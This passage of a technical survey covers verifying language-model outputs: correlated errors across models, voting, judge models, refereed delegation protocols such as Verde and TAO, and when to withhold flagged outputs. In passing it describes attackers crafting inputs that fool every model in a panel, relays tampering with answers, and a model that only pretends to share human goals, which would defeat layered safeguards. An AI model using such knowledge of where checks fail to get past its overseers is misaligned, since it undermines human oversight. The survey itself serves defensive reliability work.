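A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did models with the same architecture or a similar size. After accounting for these factors, more accurate models still had more similar errors. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often, compared with 2.2 points for two models from the same company. On HuggingFace, being from the same company had a larger effect than accuracy.

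Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models share more of their errors. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of its total.

In the study of generated code, by contrast, stronger models had less similar failures. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match, while Pato Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two imperfect programs fail the same tests, after removing programs that failed basic tests. It is too early to say that better models will generally be worse at checking each other.

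Correlation also weakens the simple alarm in which a user accepts an answer only when two models agree. With independent errors on four-option questions, that rule cut the error rate from 10% to 0.41%. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on 3.7% of questions. If they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer on 2.2% of all questions, and 2.6% of accepted answers are wrong. The models also disagree less often, on 14.1% of questions instead of 18.7%, so a user who judged the check by how rarely it raised an alarm would think it had improved.

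In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues asked 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which model is right.

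Majority voting removed more than a third of a typical model's errors and beat 11 of the 15 models, so the paper's conclusion that it "does not help" is too strong. The four models that beat the vote could be identified only with an answer key. Correlated errors still greatly reduced the benefit of voting. The models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

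The 87% figure also shouldn't be compared with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. It may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed counts as full agreement, and two models choosing wrong options at random would score 67% on average. Manrique and colleagues also report that models cluster by ability and not by company, but they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones, and accurate models agree mostly because they are right.

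### Common-mode failure in other checks

In a *common-mode failure*, one cause makes several redundant components fail at once. Such causes matter most when the components are reliable. If two servers each return a wrong result once in a million requests, and their faults are independent, both will be wrong on one request in a trillion. If just 1% of those faults come from a cause common to both servers, both will be wrong on about one request in 100 million, or 10,000 times as often. Better hardware in each server wouldn't prevent the failures caused by a shared software bug.

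Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could have caused correlated errors, since two servers running the same compiled program could both exclude the most probable token and still agree. Using a different chip and compiler for the second run would avoid this but bring back rounding differences. An operator therefore has to choose between an exact comparison, which misses bugs shared by both runs, and a tolerant one, which misses small errors.

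A judge model is also a weaker check when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. When the judge and the model being graded picked the same wrong option, the judge marked it as right. Every judge they tested overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

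Anchan and Sen put this into a formula. Suppose a checker catches a fraction q of the generator's failures when it doesn't share their cause, and none when it does. If it shares the cause of a fraction s of the failures, it catches q(1 − s) of them overall. Take a generator that fails 10% of the time and a checker with q = 80%. Each alarm triggers one retry, which is as reliable as the first attempt. If the checker shares none of the causes, the final failure rate is 2.8%. If it shares the cause of half the failures, the rate is 6.4%, and raising q to 100% would lower that only to 5.5%.

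Attackers can create correlation on purpose. An input designed to fool one model sometimes fools others too, and an attacker with access to the same models can test inputs privately and send only one that fools them all. Suppose a random attack text fools each of three models 10% of the time. If the models fail independently, one text in 1,000 fools all three. In the common-cause model with ρ = 0.3, about one in 33 does. A correlation measured on ordinary questions would be a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the models fail together.

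Layered safeguards have the same problem on a larger scale. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, in a system that fails only if all ten do. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, it fails in 10% of cases and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even a weak correlation removes most of the protection. If 1% of each technique's failures come from a shared cause that makes all ten fail together, the system fails about once in 1,000 cases.

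Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe, including training on human feedback and debate between models, against seven conditions in which they might fail. For example, developers might refuse to make the sacrifices that safety requires, or a model might only pretend to share human goals. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical and concerns training models rather than checking outputs, but output checks can share dependencies too. For example, replay and fingerprints may both use the same trusted copy of a model. If somebody loads the wrong weights into that copy, both checks will accept a provider that made the same mistake.

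### When wrong answers scatter

The voting formulas above depend only on whether each voter is right or wrong. That is enough for yes-or-no questions, but an open question can have many wrong answers, so the right answer can win without a majority.

If 15 independent voters are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 21% of the time. If they are equally accurate on an open-ended question and no two wrong answers match, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two voters give it, which happens 99.5% of the time.

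Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that voting, or taking the most common of several answers, works well on reasoning tasks because a model's arithmetic slips tend to fall in different places on each attempt and lead to different wrong answers. When the model lacks a fact, however, it tends to give the same wrong answer every time. They cite work in which voting raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. They are summarizing other people's results, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

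This fits the evidence reasonably well. The leaderboards and the legal benchmark mostly test knowledge and offer only a few wrong options, so wrong votes can't spread across many answers. Their results therefore don't show that voting is useless for calculations. The gain from voting also tends to shrink as models improve, according to work that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, so the 17.9-point gain in a 2023 experiment is probably larger than a current model would get.

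Extra votes also use computing power that could be used in other ways, for example to let one model reason for longer. In Anchan and Sen's analysis, voting is more accurate given enough computing power if the voters fail together on a smaller share of questions than a single model gets wrong however long it reasons. With the 3% limit from the common-cause example, voting would eventually be more accurate than a single model whose error rate levels off at 5%, but less accurate than one whose error rate levels off at 2%.

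### Choosing models by their joint errors

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. For correlated errors, they propose starting with the most accurate model and adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the right answer beyond what the current members' answers provide. Estimating this requires a set of questions with known answers.

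They tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They turned each question into true-or-false items and used 80% of the items to learn how the models' errors are correlated.

| | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the panel | 5 | 6 |
| Error, most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Error, models chosen by joint errors | 16.3% | 14.1% |
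| Error, best single model (one run) | 16.9% | 15.0% |

On MedMCQA, the rule based on accuracy alone picked four OpenAI models in a row. The new method picked two, then added models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Correlations between hidden scores were about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different companies.

On MedMCQA, a panel of the most accurate models did no better than the best of them alone. Choosing the members well gained only about 0.6 percentage points and required five times as many queries. A rule that selected only for diversity, by penalizing similar predictions, did worse. It soon added a model with 66% accuracy, and the panel's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

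Adding models to the panel eventually raised the error rate too. To combine the votes, the method estimates how often each pattern of answers occurs for true items and for false ones. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but the MMLU experiment had only 8,000 items to learn from, so many patterns rarely appeared. With all 13 models, the error rate was about 17.1%, higher than that of the best single model. A simple majority vote avoids this estimation problem but ignores the information in the joint errors. With either method, a panel chosen on medical questions may have quite different joint errors on legal ones.

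Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, keep the same models but replace vote counting with an auditor model. Their system splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, so the solutions form a tree. Where branches diverge, the auditor compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported one. If nine of ten models make the same mistake, their matching steps form one branch, which the auditor compares with the tenth model's alternative.

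Language models tend to favour the popular branch even when its evidence is weaker, so the team trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches in which popularity did not reliably indicate the right one. Averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organizing the models, the system was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it picked the right answer 65% of the time. An ordinary judge model that read the full solutions did about as well overall as majority voting.

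The experiments used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), which make more of the slips that a careful reader can spot. The method can't help when no branch is right, and an auditor that shares the majority's misconception may well prefer the majority's reasoning.

### Mixing different kinds of check

Adding another model leaves some causes of failure in place, because all the models answer from what they learned in training. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability on legal questions has to come from better individual models or from giving them authoritative sources. In general, a second check is most useful when it doesn't depend on whatever could have made the first one wrong.

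| Redundant arrangement | What could defeat all of it | A check that avoids this dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A rerun on the same chip | A manufacturing defect | A rerun on another chip |
| Two servers with the same software | A compiler or sampler bug | Replay with separately written software |
| Replay and fingerprints from one trusted copy | Wrong weights in that copy | The developer's checksum for the weights |
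| Several models answering from memory | A common misconception | A calculation, a test or a source document |
| Several filters on a tool call's contents | A plausible edit by a relay | The provider's signature |

Checks of different kinds can catch more faults together than independent checks would. Suppose that half of all faults are arithmetic errors and half are sampler bugs. A checksum that catches 90% of the arithmetic errors and no sampler bugs catches 45% of all faults. Adding a second checksum with the same detection rates can raise this to 50% at most, because it also misses the sampler bugs. Two independent checks that each caught 45% of faults would together catch about 70%. But pairing the checksum with a sampler test that catches 90% of sampler bugs and no arithmetic errors catches 90% of all faults, because each check catches the kind of fault the other misses.

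False alarms also add up. If each of two checks flags 1% of sound outputs and an alarm from either counts, nearly 2% of sound outputs will raise an alarm, unless the checks tend to flag the same ones.

The checksum and the sampler test each detect 45% of faults, so their individual detection rates wouldn't show which pair of checks to choose. An operator can compare pairs by injecting the same faults into a system that runs both checks and counting the faults that neither catches. This takes more faults than testing one check, because fewer faults get past both. If the operator injects only bit flips, the results will overstate how well two checksums work together against other faults.

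## Correcting or withholding an output after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator can run the calculation again, repair the result, choose between competing results or withhold the output. Correction usually takes more resources than detection, and most systems have a safe mode to fall back on. According to Reviriego and colleagues, this is why designers often aim only to detect errors.

### Running the calculation again

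Retrying on the same machine works only if the fault has passed. That is a reasonable assumption for a bit flip that affects a single run, because the system loads fresh data for the next one. A deterministic bug produces the same wrong result every time. A retry would often not have fixed Anthropic's routing error either, since once a user was sent to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go to the same server.

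Some faults last as long as the conditions that cause them. A chip running at too low a voltage may make new errors on the second attempt, so Xie and colleagues list raising the voltage as a recovery method, as well as recomputing. They leave out permanent faults, which they consider fairly easy to detect. But checksums raised few or no alarms on 14 of the 15 faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied, which suggests otherwise.

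Retries can also let more bad answers reach the user. Suppose a persistent fault makes every answer bad in a slightly different way, and the detector catches 90% of bad answers, independently each time. If the operator withholds the output after the first alarm, the user gets a bad answer 10% of the time. If the operator allows three retries, that rises to 34%, because the detector could miss a bad answer on any of the four attempts.

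Rerunning the calculation on another machine corrects an error caused by a defective chip, but not one caused by a compiler bug or a damaged weights file that both machines use. It doesn't help against a dishonest relay either, because the relay can edit the second answer as well.

During training, a retry means restarting from a checkpoint of saved weights. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), checkpoints often take up terabytes, and the cause of silent data corruption is hard to find. A restart removes the damage only if the checkpoint was saved before the damage occurred. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the weights drifted while the training loss looked normal, so an operator could easily save damaged weights and later reload them.

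### Repairing a result or voting on it

A repair is reliable only when the fault matches the pattern the method was designed for. Row and column sums can fix one wrong number in a matrix but may not locate two, and a memory code that corrects single bit flips may turn a triple flip into a different wrong word. A majority vote works only when most voters are right, and a shared cause of failure can make most of them wrong.

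Any repair also requires information that determines the correct value. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor from a model without first detecting it. But the paper also proves that some models are no easier to repair than to learn again from fresh examples, if the repairer can see only their inputs and outputs. The proof uses functions with no structure, like a table of unrelated entries. If an attacker changes one entry, the repairer can't infer its original value from the others.

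### Letting a referee settle a dispute

*Refereed delegation* can settle a disagreement between two providers, which a vote can't, and it works even when most providers are dishonest. A client gives the same task to several providers, and a referee with little computing power decides between their answers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this for ordinary computer programs. If two runs of a program start in the same state and end in different ones, they must first diverge at some step. The referee only has to find and check that step instead of rerunning the whole program.

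Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to neural networks. Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and save 20 checkpoints along the way:

1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, each provider sends the hashes of its 20 checkpoints, which are 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first one that differs.
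3. Both providers rerun the 400 steps before that checkpoint and send a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes diverge and send a hash after each one. The referee now knows the first training step on which they disagree.
4. Each provider lists the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. Every entry includes hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
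5. The referee decides which version of that entry is right.

The referee's last decision depends on what the providers disagree about. If they list different operations, the referee consults the model's definition. If they list different inputs, the referee traces the disputed input to its source, either the checkpoint or an earlier operation. The providers have already agreed on both, so the referee can use a short proof to tell whose input is genuine. The referee has to perform the operation only if the outputs differ. Performing it takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

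In this example the providers rerun about 420 of the 8,000 steps, or 5%. More frequent checkpoints reduce the rerun but need more storage. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes, while 100 take a few terabytes and cut the rerun to about 1%. The same procedure works when a model answers questions, if each pass through the model counts as a step.

If at least one provider is right, the referee accepts its output, however many others are wrong and whether they cheated or had a faulty chip. If every provider is wrong and their outputs differ, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining wrong output. If they all return the same wrong output, nobody disputes it. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as could happen if they rented from the same data centre.

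The design creates one such dependence. The referee compares hashes, so honest providers must get bit-identical results. To ensure this, all providers run RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on every type of GPU. A bug in RepOps could give every provider the same wrong result.

RepOps also slows the model down. On an A100 GPU, the 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer to answer than with standard software, so two providers together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. In the worst case that Arun and colleagues report, training a 1-billion-parameter model on an older T4 GPU took 374% longer, which brings the total to about 9.5 times the work. They estimate that cryptographic proofs multiply the work by 10,000 or more. Their introduction gives the slowdown for large matrix multiplications as under 30%, but they measured about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on another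 GPU. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas most large models run in faster 16-bit formats, so switching to RepOps would probably slow them down more than these figures suggest.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a referee narrow a dispute even further, to a single neuron. Each of the two parties commits to all the model's internal values in a fixed order, with a hash of everything earlier attached to each value. Comparing the two parties' middle entries shows whether their runs have already diverged, so each round halves the search. A billion values take 30 rounds, after which the referee checks one weighted sum. The right claim always wins if one party is honest and both accept the same commitment to the right weights.

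The same paper describes a protocol for a single provider that needs less computation. The client picks a random output neuron, checks its value against the weights and the neurons that feed into it, then moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because two models' values often differ only in late layers. The provider needs only milliseconds to produce the evidence. But if the check fails, the client can only reject the answer, because there is no second provider to supply a replacement.

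### Disputes that allow for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to dispute a model's output without requiring identical results from each run. One provider runs the model and commits to its answer, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the model and starts a dispute if the results differ by more than a threshold based on measurements from four types of GPU. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one operation, using a separate threshold for each operation.

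TAO can check the final operation against a calculated limit on plausible rounding error or have a small committee vote using the measured thresholds. For language models, the measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated limits. Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who made small changes throughout the model Qwen3-8B to alter the next token. The attack succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under a strict worst-case limit, up to 2.4% under a limit based on probable rounding errors, and never under the measured thresholds. However, the committee needs an honest majority, which refereed delegation does not, though TAO relies on it for only one operation.

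TAO adds little overhead when nobody disputes an output. The settings it requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem.

However, a wrong answer that nobody challenges becomes final. Yao and colleagues give 5% as a representative chance of catching a cheat, which would leave 95% of wrong answers in place. They rely on fines to discourage cheating. At that detection rate, with no false alarms, the fine has to be more than 20 times what a provider saves by running a cheaper model. That may well deter a provider who wants to save money. For targeted tampering, they argue that an attack costs far more than the fee for the task, but they leave out what the attacker gains from the altered answer, which could far exceed the fee if it redirects a large bank transfer.

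### When detection implies correction

A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many. A similar relation holds for some detectors of altered inputs. Attackers can often make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing the image slightly. Many researchers have tried to detect such images instead of labelling them correctly, assuming that detection is easier. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier.

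Here, a detector is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is *robust* for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the right label or refuses. The theorem shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that always answers and correctly labels every altered image within ε/2 of x.

To label an altered image x̂, the new classifier first runs the detector on it. If the detector outputs a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image.

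The proof is short. Suppose the attacker changed x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector answers on x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it refuses, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so its distance from x is at most

ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at that distance, so its label for x′ must be right.

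In a simplified example, each image is a position on a line, with unaltered cats at 0 and unaltered dogs at 10. The detector answers "cat" within 1 of 0, answers "dog" within 1 of 10 and refuses everywhere else. An attacker who can move an input by up to 8 never gets a wrong label, so ε is 8. If the attacker moves a cat to 4, the detector refuses, but the search covers 0 to 8, and the detector answers only "cat" or refuses in that range.

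This search is easy on a line, but for real images there are far too many candidates to try, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier.

The reverse result turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses whenever any image within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. If it accepts an altered image x̂ within ε of x, take the point halfway between them. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly, and within ε/2 of x̂, so x̂ has the same label. (Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. Two words that differ in one bit don't have one.)

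Building a detector from a classifier loses accuracy on unaltered images, whereas building a classifier from a detector does not. The loss occurs because the detector also rejects any unaltered image that is close to one with a different label. If a classifier labels 90% of unaltered images correctly but is robust on only 79%, the detector is guaranteed to answer correctly on only 79% of them.

Tramèr used the theorem to test published claims. One detector for small photographs was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies that a classifier exists with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, 1.45. The best classifier known at the time had 30% accuracy. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, although in one case the difference was only 7% versus 5%. The claims could still be true if an impractically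 slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

The theorem doesn't limit what signatures or replay can detect, because both use evidence from outside the altered data. Tramèr's detector uses only the altered image. If a camera signs its photographs, a verifier can detect a single changed pixel without identifying what the picture shows, so perfect detection of edits doesn't imply that anyone can classify unsigned pictures well. Replay gets its evidence from a trusted copy of the model. The proof also covers only changes of limited size, whereas a relay can replace an entire answer.

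### Withholding the output

Withholding an output works only if doing without it is safe and there is still time to stop it. If a service shows text as the model writes it, the user may have read the faulty part before the alarm. A tool call is easier to protect, because the software can wait for the check to finish before running the call.

The harm from each possible mistake depends on what happens when the system stops. For example, stopping an assistant that prepares bank transfers may only delay a payment, but stopping a system that steers a car on a motorway could cause a crash.

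| Mistake | Bank transfer (stopping is safe) | Steering (stopping is dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | The wrong transfer goes out | The car follows a wrong command |
| False alarm | An employee checks a sound transfer | The car loses a sound command |
| Wrong repair | A wrong transfer goes out, marked as corrected | The car follows a wrong command, perhaps a milder one |

Let p be the probability that a flagged output is wrong, h the expected harm from using a wrong output and f the expected harm from withholding any output. Withholding is better than using the output if

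p > f/h.

If a wrong transfer costs $10,000 and a manual check costs $5, the operator should withhold a transfer when p is above 0.05%. In the earlier example of rare corruption, about 0.1% of flagged outputs were corrupted, so withholding would be worthwhile. If the manual check cost $20, the threshold would rise to 0.2% and withholding would not be worthwhile.

For the car, suppose a wrong steering command causes a crash one time in 100, and cutting off the steering causes a crash one time in 50. Then f/h is 2, and since p can't exceed 1, the car should follow the suspect command even if the alarm is certainly right. If the car has a simple backup that keeps it in its lane while it slows down, and using that backup leads to a crash one time in 1,000, f/h falls to 0.1 and the car should switch to the backup when p is above 10%. Such a backup is hard to build because it also has to perceive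 the road.

We can use the same figures to decide when to attempt a repair on an output that is certainly wrong, assuming that a failed repair does as much harm as the original error. The bank should prefer a manual check unless the repair succeeds more than 99.95% of the time. For a car without a backup, even a repair that works half the time is useful, because it cuts the risk of a crash from 1% to 0.5%, whereas cutting off the steering would raise it to 2%. With the backup, the repair would have to work more than 90% of the time to be the better choice.

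Attackers can also exploit a system that stops whenever it detects an error, as the Rowhammer attack on the A6000 did by repeatedly disabling the GPU.

### What detection and correction require

| Mechanism | What detection requires | What correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and memory codes | Fewer flips than the code's distance | Fewer flips than half the distance, or missing bits in known positions |
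| Checksums on matrix products | Right inputs, and an error larger than the rounding | An error pattern that the sums can locate, or a sound recomputation |
| Repeated computation | A second run without the same fault | A fault that has passed, or a majority of sound runs |
| Replay | The right model, input and sampling settings | Enough computing power for the trusted copy to write the answer |
| Statistical tests | Trusted reference answers, and a fault that affects enough outputs | A different provider, since the test doesn't identify the bad answers |
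| Anomaly detection | Bad outputs that look different from sound ones | A sound rerun (moving values back into range only limits the damage) |
| Signatures | A genuine public key, and data that were right at signing | The original text, by a route that the attacker doesn't control |
| Attestation | Hardware keys that are still secret, and a program that somebody has audited | A new run on hardware that passes the check |
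| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the right weights | A new run with a valid proof |
| Comparison between models | Models that make different mistakes | More votes for the right answer than for any wrong one, or outside evidence |
| Refereed delegation | Providers whose results differ when one is wrong | One provider that is right, and a disputed step that the referee can check |
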